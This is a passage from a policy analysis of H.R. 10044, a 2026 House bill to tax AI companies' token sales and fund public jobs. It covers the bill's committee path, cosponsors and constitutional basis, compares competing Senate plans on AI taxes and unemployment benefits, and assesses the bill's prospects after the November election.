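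None of the bill's four supporters sat on Ways and Means, the committee that would have to approve the tax. Richard Neal of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a separate tax bill on August 6 about agreements to release the president from tax claims. Neither Neal nor any of that bill's 18 cosponsors had signed on to Casar's bill by September 2.

### Why a double referral adds a hurdle

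A bill normally needs a markup, the committee meeting at which members amend and vote on it, before it can reach the House floor. H.R. 10044 would normally need two markups. The Education and Workforce Committee could not approve the whole bill and send it on by itself, because House rules bar a committee without authority over taxes from reporting a tax.

Either chair could therefore hold up the bill. The referral lets the Speaker set a deadline for the second committee, which could move the bill along, but Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had no evident reason to set one.

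The two committees could also approve parts of the bill that don't match. If Education and Workforce approved the jobs program and Ways and Means removed the tax, the program's trust fund would receive no money. If Ways and Means only halved the rates, the 30,000 jobs in the earlier example would fall to 15,000. Party leaders can fix such mismatches before a floor vote, but they have to want the bill enough to spend time on it.

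Double referrals are fairly common. Six of the 26 House bills introduced on August 6 went to more than one committee, and a bill on wildfires went to nine. Republican control of both committees was a much bigger obstacle for Casar than the second referral.

### Hearings, votes and cost estimates

As of September 2, the published record showed no hearing, markup, discharge petition, Senate companion or cost estimate for H.R. 10044. In late August, PRIA listed the bill as "Introduced", with no roll call votes. This lack of action is weak evidence of hostility, since the House did little business in August and most bills never get a hearing.

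A discharge petition forces a bill out of committee if 218 House members sign it. Members can start one once a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. Democrats held fewer than 218 seats, so they would have needed Republican signatures even if every Democrat had signed.

A matching Senate bill, known as a companion, would have shown that Casar had an ally there, but it could not have replaced his bill because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. Senators who wanted AI companies to pay more had their own plans. In late September, for example, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), a press release from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, announced a separate bill with its own trust fund for workers.

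The bill has no cost estimate because no committee has marked it up. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it, using revenue figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation. Sponsors can ask the Joint Committee for figures earlier, but they do not have to publish them.

Estimators would first need to know whether the tax covers only the tokens that companies sell, as Rep. Greg Casar's office describes it, or also free and internal use. In the same press release, Foushee refers to "tokens used by large AI companies", which is closer to PRIA's account and to the "token usage" in the bill's official title, and makes the broader reading somewhat more likely. Ways and Means could decide this in a markup instead of leaving it to the Treasury.

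The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

### The constitutional statement

Casar cited the power to regulate commerce (Article I, Section 8, Clause 3) in the constitutional statement that House rules require. The power to tax and spend for the general welfare comes from Clause 1 of the same section.

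Other sponsors cited different constitutional authority that day. Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania cited Clause 1 for a change to the tax credit for low-income housing. Neal cited all of Section 8 for his bill, which is the safer practice because it covers both powers.

Casar's choice of clause should have no legal effect. The House does not check whether a sponsor has cited the right one, and the Supreme Court has upheld a tax that Congress defended mainly as a regulation of commerce, the penalty for going without health insurance. In that 2012 case, five justices concluded that the commerce power did not allow Congress to make people buy insurance, but the Court upheld the penalty as a tax. H.R. 10044 calls its charge a tax, so it should be an easier case.

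H.R. 10044 appears to meet Clause 1's requirement that excise taxes be uniform throughout the United States. Its tax rate would follow national unemployment, so it would be the same in every state. A rate that followed each state's own unemployment would be much riskier in court.

### Who signed the bill

| Member | District | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar (sponsor) | Texas 35th | August 6 |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4th | August 6 |
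| Sara Jacobs | California 51st | August 6 |
| Ro Khanna | California 17th | August 20 |

Khanna stands out among the four because his district includes part of Silicon Valley and the headquarters of Nvidia. His name appears in the Congressional Record for August 20. The lists of added sponsors for August 27, August 31, September 1 and September 2 have no new names for H.R. 10044. Members can add their names until the last committee reports a bill, so the September figure may not be final.

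Four cosponsors is a small number even for a progressive bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a public housing bill the same day with 40, including Casar. The comparison is a little unfair, since the number of first-day cosponsors mostly depends on how long a sponsor spent collecting names, and Casar may have preferred to launch quickly. But the wildfire bill gained seven cosponsors in the lists between August 20 and September 2, while Casar's gained one.

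The Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members, so the great majority of Casar's group had not signed by then. Members sometimes hold back because they are waiting for a party position or because nobody has asked them to sign. None of the four lists shows a member withdrawing from the bill.

### How progressives promoted it

Casar promoted the bill heavily. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) described a "media blitz" within a week of the bill's introduction. The tax was one of several AI proposals in that campaign, and progressives also wanted stronger data privacy and limits on AI surveillance.

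Casar hoped to win over some Republicans on surveillance rather than taxes. He told Semafor that progressives could refuse to renew certain warrantless surveillance powers without reforms, an issue on which they had worked with hardline conservatives before. He also wanted to stop the government from buying personal data it would otherwise need legal authority to collect.

On jobs, Casar expected support from the right to come later. He described local protests against data centers as "tremors of a bigger political earthquake" and predicted that Republican voters would join the opposition once people started losing their jobs. He may be right, but the bill's sponsors want Congress to act before mass layoffs, and his forecast implies that Republican votes may be hard to win until the layoffs happen.

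On October 29, Casar and Maxine Waters of California, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution on a different economic danger, the possible collapse of AI companies (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). It opposes any federal rescue if they collapse. "A.I. companies that fail should go bankrupt," Casar said. The resolution also warns that AI companies owe trillions of dollars, much of it to lightly regulated private lenders.

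Eleven other Democrats joined them, including Foushee but not Jacobs or Khanna. The teachers' union AFT and Demand Progress Action endorsed the resolution, as they had H.R. 10044. Such a resolution is easier to support than a tax because it would not change the law or cost anyone money.

The resolution also calls for federal spending to create jobs, but it does not demand a tax on AI. There is a good reason to keep the two apart. H.R. 10044 pays for jobs with a tax on AI sales, which makes sense if AI succeeds and replaces workers. If the industry collapsed instead, unemployment would rise while the companies that owed the tax were shrinking or going bankrupt.

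The resolution calls for aid that starts immediately in a downturn. Unemployment benefits can do that, but the bill's competitive grants would probably be too slow. If Congress took both dangers seriously, it would need money for jobs from a source other than the AI industry.

### Democratic leaders and moderates

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, urged Congress to move quickly on AI, as ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reported on September 13. Four days later, *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. That was about half the party's House members and more than 25 times the number who had signed Casar's bill.

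The 107 Democrats asked for votes on safeguards, not on a tax, and Jeffries's appeal was about AI in general. A member could, without contradiction, support rules against dangerous AI and oppose a tax on its ordinary use. But the letter shows how many Democrats would publicly support an AI measure when it became a party priority. Casar spent part of September promoting his separate bill to pause advanced AI development, which may have drawn attention away from the tax.

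Semafor reported in August that House Democrats had a "tremendous appetite" to regulate AI if they won the chamber. A Democratic-led commission of lawmakers was already preparing proposals, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Semafor did not indicate that either effort would include Casar's tax.

House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker in November by 251 votes to 11, after the party won the House. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, reported that a Jeffries staffer had built an AI program that drafted political advice. In September, a memo from the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and the office had never used its material. The memo is therefore poor evidence of his views on any AI bill. It also followed a researcher's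 public warning about AI, not a debate about taxes.

Two moderates, New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler, proposed a tax credit for companies that train their workers, according to Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*. Gottheimer argued that "change is coming" and that workers must be ready for it if America is to keep its lead in AI. Casar's bill, by contrast, would raise taxes on companies that sell AI.

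Gottheimer had not signed on to H.R. 10044 by September 2, but his own bill does not show that he opposed it, because Congress could pass both. A moderate who wanted AI companies to pay for the training credit might find Casar's tax useful without liking his jobs program.

### Republicans and the White House

No Republican had signed on to the bill by September 2. In *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Leddy quotes Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC, a former aide to the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, as "not hearing anything" about AI tax proposals from the Republican side. Kumar was discussing AI taxes in general, and his remark is one adviser's impression. Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota had already spoken against AI taxes in June.

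Kumar's explanation relies on an August 31 social media post by President Trump. Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". He said the centers would bring "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", and that China "could not be happier" with the movement against them.

The passages Leddy quotes are about data centers and do not mention Casar's bill or a tax on AI, but Kumar took the post as a sign that Trump wanted the country to embrace AI to compete with China. He suspected that congressional Republicans would "think twice about wandering onto the tax AI playing field". This is a reasonable inference, since a Republican who welcomed data centers but also wanted to tax AI sales would risk a public quarrel with the president.

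Kumar described Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Bernie Moreno of Ohio as "more open" than other Republicans to raising corporate taxes. That might not help H.R. 10044, because Casar chose to tax AI sales instead of profits. A Republican who wanted the most profitable companies to pay more might object to a tax that also falls on start-ups that are losing money.

He also asked whether an AI tax should discourage AI, as tobacco taxes discourage smoking, or raise money for displaced workers. Gordon and Patel see a conflict between those goals, which Ways and Means would have to resolve when setting the rate.

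Kumar and Casar partly agree on retraining. Kumar said the federal government has long done poorly at retraining workers on a large scale, because communities differ so much and people can't easily move from West Virginia to Texas for a job. Grants for local jobs would avoid some of that difficulty, as long as an organization in the right place applied for and won one.

The bill would allow up to a fifth of its trust fund to go to programs under the main federal training law. The American Action Forum found that two of the main programs under that law place people in jobs in the short term but do not teach the skills employers will need later. Veronica Goodman of the left-leaning Center for American Progress also wants to modernize the programs, but she partly blames a lack of money, saying the United States spends a fifth as much on workforce programs as other advanced economies do on average.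 The House Education and Workforce Committee would have to decide whether new funding could fix the programs or would only enlarge them.

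## Other 2026 proposals in Congress on AI and work

Casar's bill competed with several other proposals to fund help for workers by taxing AI companies or data centers. These came from Senate Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, and each would use a different tax to fund a different kind of help. The proposals with Republican sponsors would subsidize training or collect information about job losses, and none would tax AI.

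### Kelly's three taxes

On September 24, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the plan closest to Casar's. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three new taxes on the largest technology companies, which would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council of AI experts from labor, higher education and workforce development. Kelly had proposed the fund a year earlier, according to *Sen. Kelly Unveils “AI for America” Plan* (2025), a summary of his policy blueprint by the law firm Akin.

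Kelly's tax on AI use would depend on the data AI generates, which may be narrower than Casar's token calculation. If a lawyer asks a model to summarize a long contract, the model might read 100,000 tokens and write 500. Kelly's tax would presumably count only the 500. Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would cover the value of all 100,500 if it taxes every token a model processes.

Kelly's advertising tax would cover income from free chatbots, which Casar's tax might miss. Kelly's tax on excess profits would spare resellers with thin margins, which H.R. 10044 would hit hardest, but the government would first have to decide how much profit is normal. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the three taxes would raise.

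Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. This would avoid the delay in Casar's bill, which would leave the Work Protection Administration without tax revenue for at least a year after enactment. But if Kelly's taxes raised only $3 billion a year, repaying the Treasury would take all the revenue for ten years.

Kelly would spend the money on a wider range of help than Casar would. He would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former pay for 26 weeks, support small businesses, and give grants for paid service positions that lead to careers. The positions would be in work that relies on qualities such as judgment, trust and physical presence, a category that probably includes much of the care work H.R. 10044 would fund.

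Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) include former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, former Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner Erika McEntarfer and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Shirley said that the companies bringing in AI should pay for the harm it causes. One United Food and Commercial Workers local and one Teamsters local also endorsed the bill.

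The teachers' union AFT and the economic adviser Gene Sperling backed both Kelly's bill and the launch of Casar's. Roll Call reported that Kelly's bill had no cosponsors on September 25, a day after he introduced it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax and a jobs guarantee in a magazine article. Her proposal is closer to Casar's plan than to Kelly's, but she did not turn it into a bill with rates and definitions. In October she instead cosponsored a bill that would improve unemployment benefits.

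### Warner's data center bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would pay for retraining by ending a tax break for AI data centers. The purpose clause of his bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), contrasts this with "taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly", which Casar proposes. The published text has no bill number and lists Warner as the only sponsor.

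The tax break, bonus depreciation, lets businesses deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Warner would deny it to any property in an AI data center, meaning one that has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20% of its use to AI. A data center at 19% could still deduct all its equipment immediately, while one at 20% would lose the deduction even for servers unrelated to AI.

Losing the immediate deduction would mostly make companies pay tax sooner, not pay more. Suppose a profitable company buys $100 million of servers. At the 21% corporate rate, an immediate deduction saves it $21 million in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $4.2 million a year. The Treasury would collect $16.8 million more in the first year and $4.2 million less in each of the next four.

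The bill would move each year's increase in revenue into a National Workforce Transition Fund. In this example, the fund could spend $16.8 million on training even though the Treasury would lose the same amount over the following four years. New construction would sustain the increase, but if companies stopped building data centers, the tax change would soon reduce revenue and the fund would receive nothing. H.R. 10044 would also lose revenue if the AI industry collapsed.

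On July 21, Warner also introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), which would end the same tax break and make data centers report their electricity and water use. If this bill became law first, the retraining fund could get no money, because it would receive only revenue raised by the tax changes in its own bill.

The retraining bill is more precise than Casar's about who should get help. It gives priority to people on unemployment benefits, workers whose hours or pay have fallen, and recent graduates who face weaker hiring. Many people in the last two groups would not count as unemployed, so their difficulties would not raise the tax under H.R. 10044. Nobody would have to prove that AI was the main cause of their difficulties. The Labor Department would use data such as wage records and hiring trends to decide which groups to favor.

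Most of the help would be training. Local agencies could pay approved providers through individual accounts, and participants could get support such as child care or transportation. A separate program would give states grants for degrees and other qualifications. Its students would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they did not finish, so a student on a $12,000 course would pay $4,000 in total if they completed it and $8,000 if they dropped out. The second payment discourages people from quitting casually, but it could also penalize someone who leaves because they have found a job.

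Employers could also get grants if they submitted a plan that favored retraining or moving workers over laying them off. They would have to set targets, consult the workers and accept that the government could recover the grant if they broke the agreement. Some employers would take the money for workers they had always meant to keep. The bill tries to limit this by requiring that grants add to existing spending, including employers' own.

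A new board in the Labor Department would advise on the spending. Business, labor, and a combined government and education group would each get a third of its appointed seats. Congress would still have to approve any use of the fund through spending bills. The tax change and the programs would end after five years, so Warner's fund would be a poor way to pay for the permanent jobs that Casar wants.

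### Wyden's tax on data centers

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, wants to end several tax breaks for data centers and add a new tax. Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a white paper on the proposal on August 6, the day Casar introduced his bill. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) describes the new tax as a "low single-digit" excise tax.

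Besides bonus depreciation, the white paper would end benefits for data centers in Opportunity Zones, areas where investors get lower capital gains taxes. It would also remove a tax advantage from rents that new data centers pay to real estate investment trusts, property companies that generally avoid corporate income tax by paying out most of their income to shareholders. Wyden's draft legislation, released on October 23, also targets research tax credits. The consumer group Public Citizen supported removing the three tax breaks the white paper targets in its *Response to Senator Wyden’s Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026).

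The August white paper left open how to spend the revenue from the new tax. EY (2026) quotes the staff as seeking comments on that question, though Wyden thought one priority should be "to directly aid those adversely affected". By October, he was presenting the tax as a way to fund help for workers.

Wyden's tax could affect some AI use that Casar's would not. If an insurer rents servers to run an open-weight model, H.R. 10044 would tax its use of the model only if that use cut workforce costs. Wyden's tax could raise the price of the servers either way. But the tax could make ordinary cloud storage more expensive too, depending on how the law defines a data center.

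### Sanders's public stake in AI companies

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make AI companies pay in shares instead of money. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company.

A company with 100 million shares would therefore issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to its employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government. Some companies would first have to separate their AI business, and the tax would apply only to that business.

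A trust fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend up to 5% of their average value each year. The bill mentions direct payments to Americans, health care, education and housing, but leaves the choice to Congress. It does not reserve anything for people who lose their jobs.

If the shares were worth $1 trillion, the fund could pay out $50 billion a year before administrative costs, or roughly $150 each for about 340 million Americans. The bill cites as a model Alaska's oil fund, which paid residents $1,000 each in 2025. A national payment of $1,000 would cost $340 billion a year and require $6.8 trillion in shares, so the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion.

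The bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and AI companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The government could therefore own a very valuable fund but have little cash to distribute.

Ownership, unlike a tax, would also give the government power over the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose company directors, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, environmental sustainability and financial soundness. A director could oppose replacing employees with AI, and the bill protects directors who put those goals ahead of profits. But if directors did this often, the shares could lose value, which would leave Congress with less to spend.

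Sanders introduced the bill as S. 4825 on June 18, and it was sent to committee that day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call reported that it still had no cosponsors in late September. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, called it unlikely to become law under Republican control, but said that the general idea of sharing AI profits with the public had supporters in the industry and both parties. OpenAI's Sam Altman supports that idea but told Sanders he could not support a 50% stake.

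### Wyden's unemployment benefits bill

Wyden announced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act alongside his data center tax on October 23. The bill would improve unemployment insurance for anyone who loses a job and add help for workers displaced by AI. Its cosponsors are fellow Democrats Warren, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Chuck Schumer of New York, the party's Senate leader. Schumer's cosponsorship gives it more visible support from the party leadership than Casar's, Kelly's or Sanders's bill has.

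The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls the bill's text a draft, and the space for the bill number is blank. CBS News and Blake both said that Wyden had introduced the bill, though Blake notes later in the same article that the proposals were drafts and says they might face long odds in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

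States currently set most of the rules for unemployment benefits, and some are much less generous than others. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028. The weekly payment would replace at least 75% of earnings in the worker's best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

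The draft would also help people whom current rules can exclude. A parent who can work only 20 hours a week would not lose benefits for refusing to look for full-time work. Someone who had been ill or caring for a relative could qualify based on earlier earnings. A separate jobseeker's allowance would support people outside the regular system, including gig workers.

Unemployment benefits could last longer when unemployment is high, and the federal government would pay the full cost of the extension. A new Transition Wages program would support workers who lost their jobs to technological change while they retrain. Blake says this support could last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report that income support could last up to two years. Both figures could be right if the longer one includes other unemployment benefits.

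Under Wyden's retraining program, workers might have to prove that AI caused their layoffs, a problem Warner's bill avoids. A decision could take months. Regular unemployment benefits would not depend on that decision, which is a good reason to make them the main source of support.

The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, endorsed the bill. So did the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash support, and Employ America, which researches policies for full employment. None of them had appeared on Casar's list of supporters in August.

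Wyden's bill expands a proposal from 2025. A summary of that proposal, Senator Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), draws on the pandemic rather than AI, arguing that emergency benefits kept people housed and fed but left the underlying system unchanged. The 2025 bill had seven sponsors, including Sanders, Warren and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists its referral to the Finance Committee that July as its last action. Much of Wyden's plan would be useful even if AI never caused mass unemployment, but the earlier version had the same advantage and did not get out of committee.

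### The Gottheimer–Lawler training credit

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler have proposed a tax credit for companies that train their workers. The Treasury would bear the cost through lower tax revenue.

The credit would help most when a company wants to keep its staff but needs them to learn new skills. An accounting firm might train its bookkeepers to check an AI model's work. A company that has decided it needs half as many bookkeepers has little reason to train the ones it no longer needs, and workers it has already dismissed get nothing from the credit. Warner's bill would cover both retained and dismissed workers, since it offers grants to employers and training to people out of work.

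### Bills to measure AI's effects on jobs

Several bills would give Congress better information before it decides what to do. Warner and Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on jobs they cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labor.

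Jacobs introduced a House bill on the same subject with Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam. Moylan's support makes the bill bipartisan, but delegates cannot vote on final passage. Horsford may be more important to Casar because he sits on the Ways and Means Committee, but he had not cosponsored H.R. 10044 as of September 2.

These reports would depend on employers' explanations, which can overstate or hide AI's role. They would still help show large changes over time, especially if they covered jobs employers left unfilled, which layoff figures don't include.

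H.R. 10044 would give businesses that run open-weight models another reason to hide that they use them, because a report of AI layoffs would be evidence that they owed the tax. Congress could bar the Treasury from using the reports, but those businesses would then be harder for the Treasury to find.

Another bill, S. 4476, would collect what the American Action Forum calls "workforce transparency data". The Labor Department could seek a court order against participating organizations that knowingly misrepresented their data. The bill provides no direct funding. The word "participating" suggests that taking part would be voluntary, in which case the organizations cutting the most jobs might stay out.

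The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat John Hickenlooper of Colorado, would improve the Labor Department's research and forecasts on AI. H.R. 10044 would also fund research with a similar aim. Congress could pass that part of Casar's bill without the tax or the jobs program.

Warner and Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota proposed the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would create a commission to study AI's economic effects and recommend policies. Rounds opposes taxing AI, so the commission gives him a way to address job losses without supporting a tax. It could also delay a decision, because members of Congress often say they want to wait for a commission's report.

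Casar and Foushee's bill would have the Government Accountability Office conduct a study, which would produce findings or recommendations at a fairly low cost. A single study would quickly go out of date because AI models are improving so fast. Quarterly reports would cost employers more but would show whether hiring was getting worse.

### What a laid-off office worker would get

The table compares H.R. 10044 with the four most detailed Senate plans for helping workers.

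| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers spending | What workers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's H.R. 10044 | Large AI companies, through a tax on token value or revenue | Grants each year, with a higher tax rate when U-4 is above 5% | A chance at a public job, or training |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Large technology companies, after a $30 billion advance from the Treasury | A worker's job loss for benefits; grants for other programs | 75% of former pay for 26 weeks, paid service jobs, help for small businesses |
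| Warner's transition fund | Companies with AI data centers, through slower tax deductions | Spending bills, with priority for workers facing disruption | Training and support services |
| Wyden's benefits bill | Employers, mostly through state payroll taxes, and the federal government | A worker's job loss, with longer benefits when unemployment is high | Up to 75% of former pay, longer support during retraining |
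| Sanders's wealth fund | Shareholders in large AI companies | Spending bills, up to 5% of the fund's value each year | Payments or services for the public, whether or not they lost a job |

Suppose an office worker who earned $80,000 a year loses her job to AI while unemployment is 4.5%. If her state pays $500 a week for 26 weeks, she would get $13,000 under existing law.

Wyden's bill would pay her much more. She earned $20,000 in her best quarter, and 75% of that is $15,000, or $1,154 a week. But if her state's average weekly wage were $1,500, the state could cap her benefit at $1,000 a week, or $26,000 over 26 weeks. In a deep recession, with unemployment at 8.5%, she could collect $52,000 over 52 weeks. She might then qualify for additional support while she retrained.

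Kelly's bill would give her $30,000 over 26 weeks if it replaced the full 75% of her pay, or $26,000 if her state could apply the same $1,000 weekly limit. She could also apply for a paid service job or get help starting a business, perhaps as a freelance bookkeeper.

Under H.R. 10044, she would still get the $13,000 in existing benefits and could apply for a public job. A care job at $50,000 would pay $30,000 less than her old one, but it would include health coverage and paid leave and might last for years. A school or housing agency might instead hire her for office work. If three people applied for every public job, two of them would not get one, and the bill would not raise their unemployment benefits.

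Warner's bill would leave her benefits at $13,000 and pay for a course. The course would help if she could train for a job employers were trying to fill, such as medical technician. It would do little for her if AI was eliminating the new job too, or if she could not afford to study once her benefits ran out. The bill also allows pilot programs for wage insurance and extra unemployment benefits, but she would have to live somewhere with a pilot to benefit from it.

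Under Sanders's bill, a laid-off worker might receive the same $150 as everyone else, assuming the fund was worth $1 trillion and had enough cash to pay it. She could benefit more if Congress spent the money on health care, particularly if she had lost her insurance along with her job.

A graduate who had never found a first office job would get nothing from a benefit set at 75% of former pay. Warner lists recent graduates as a priority for training, and Wyden's jobseeker's allowance might cover some of them. Casar's and Kelly's bills could offer them paid work, which may help young people more than benefits would. Sperling wrote in his endorsement of Kelly's bill that service jobs could give experience to entry-level workers "being squeezed out by AI".

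### Combining the proposals

Wyden's benefits and Casar's jobs would complement each other fairly well. Unemployment offices could pay people within weeks, while the Work Protection Administration was still choosing which employers to fund. People who had not found work after six months or a year could then apply for the public jobs. If the grants favored the long-term unemployed, this would also reserve the expensive jobs for people who needed them.

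Under the two bills, though, the office worker might reasonably wait until her unemployment benefits were about to end before taking the $50,000 care job. Benefits of $1,000 a week come to $52,000 a year, slightly more than the job would pay. States can stop benefits when someone refuses suitable work, so Congress would have to decide whether a care job is suitable for a former accountant.

Wyden's higher unemployment benefits also conflict with Casar's aim of narrowing the difference in cost between employing a person and using AI. States pay for regular unemployment benefits mainly by taxing employers on wages. Higher benefits would probably require many states to raise those taxes, which would make employing a person more expensive compared with using AI. Congress could avoid the problem by using an AI tax to pay for the higher benefits.

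Kelly's tax on AI use is harder to combine with Casar's because both could apply to the same sales. If Kelly's rate were also 3% of revenue, a company with $100 million in AI revenue would owe $6 million under the two bills together. Congress would probably choose one of the taxes and divide the money between benefits and jobs. Kelly's advance from the Treasury would improve H.R. 10044 by letting the jobs program start before the tax did.

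Warner's and Wyden's data center proposals overlap even more, because both would end bonus depreciation and Congress can collect that revenue only once. Wyden's excise tax could be added to either plan, but if H.R. 10044 passed, AI companies would pay one tax on the data center and another on what it produced, and they could pass both on to customers.

Sanders's public stake would also reduce the public's net gain from Casar's tax. If a company had $20 billion in AI revenue and absorbed a 3% tax, its shareholders would lose $600 million a year. The government would own half the shares, so the public would bear half of that loss. Congress might still want the tax as a quicker source of cash.

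Each plan also has its own fund and officials. Casar wants a new agency, Kelly a council, Warner a board and Sanders a commission. Combining the plans would let Congress create one agency and use the best rules from each bill. Warner's priority list and his ban on replacing existing spending would fix two weaknesses in H.R. 10044. Sanders's $200 million revenue threshold would clearly define "big AI companies".

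Winning Republican support would be the main difficulty. Lawler, Hawley, Moylan, Banks and Rounds have backed bills on training credits, reporting and research, which would cost AI companies little or nothing. Even if Congress passed all of those bills, the office worker in the example would still have only her $13,000 in existing benefits.

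## What could happen to the bill after the 2026 election

H.R. 10044 will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. Republicans control both chambers until then, so it has almost no chance. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, which makes a hearing or even a House vote on a new version much more likely. But President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Democrats do not have the votes to override him.

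### Expiry and reintroduction

Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends. Casar could introduce the same text in the 120th Congress, which begins on January 3, 2027. The House would give it a new number and send it to committee again, and Foushee, Jacobs and Khanna would have to sign on again as cosponsors. Casar would lose little by starting over, because neither committee the bill was referred to had held a hearing on it by September 2.

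He would need to change at least the dates, since the bill's money for training and research starts in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. He could also define "big AI companies" and specify whether the tax covers tokens that companies give away or use internally.

The House normally reserves its first ten bill numbers for the Speaker's priorities, so a new AI tax bill with one of those numbers would have the leadership's support. A higher number would mean only that Casar had filed the bill.

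Casar will return to Congress in January. *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus’ progressive agenda* (2026), a Texas Tribune article reprinted in the Gilmer Mirror, reports that he will again chair the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The chair meets weekly with Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker. Foushee and Jacobs represent strongly Democratic districts and, assuming both return, would be natural cosponsors again, though a bill needs only one sponsor. As of early December, none of the three appears to have announced a plan to reintroduce the bill.

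### AI in the election and in the polls

Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale. But the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures.

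*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hashim, because people who care a great deal about AI may have voted for the same party anyway. The figure also combines AI with data centers, so it includes people whose main worry was a construction site near their home. Voters were worried about data centers, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them went against the industry. But a tax on AI sales would do nothing for a neighbor's electricity bill or water supply, so these results are only loosely relevant to Casar's bill.

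The exit poll comes from a news organization and covers people who voted. The June poll on retraining was conducted for an advocacy group, Working Families Power, and covers only working-class voters. Neither result measures support for taxing AI companies to help workers, and people support retraining more readily when nobody mentions who will pay for it.

Poll results on the tax itself would depend a lot on how the question was worded. "Should big AI companies pay to create jobs?" would probably get much more support than "Should the government add 3% to the price of AI services?", although both describe the bill fairly if companies pass on some of the cost. Either side of the debate could easily run a poll that used only the wording that helped its case.

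The election may also have made lawmakers less afraid of the AI industry. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, while those that want safety rules or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Hashim notes that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race in which it was active, and expects members of Congress to fear it less. This would help Casar, but the industry was fighting over regulation in this election and could spend far more in the next one to fight a tax that could cost it billions of dollars a year.

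### The committees under Democratic control

Democrats will hold 260 House seats to the Republicans' 175. They will choose the committee chairs and the Speaker, who controls what reaches the floor. This will end Republican control of both of the bill's committees, which was its most immediate obstacle.

Richard Neal of Massachusetts is in line to chair Ways and Means, which would handle the tax. Bobby Scott of Virginia, who chaired the education and labor committee when Democrats last held the House, is likely to chair it again. That committee would handle the jobs program. Neither man had cosponsored H.R. 10044 by September 2, but this is weak evidence of their views on AI taxes, since senior committee members often avoid committing to a bill they may later have to rewrite.

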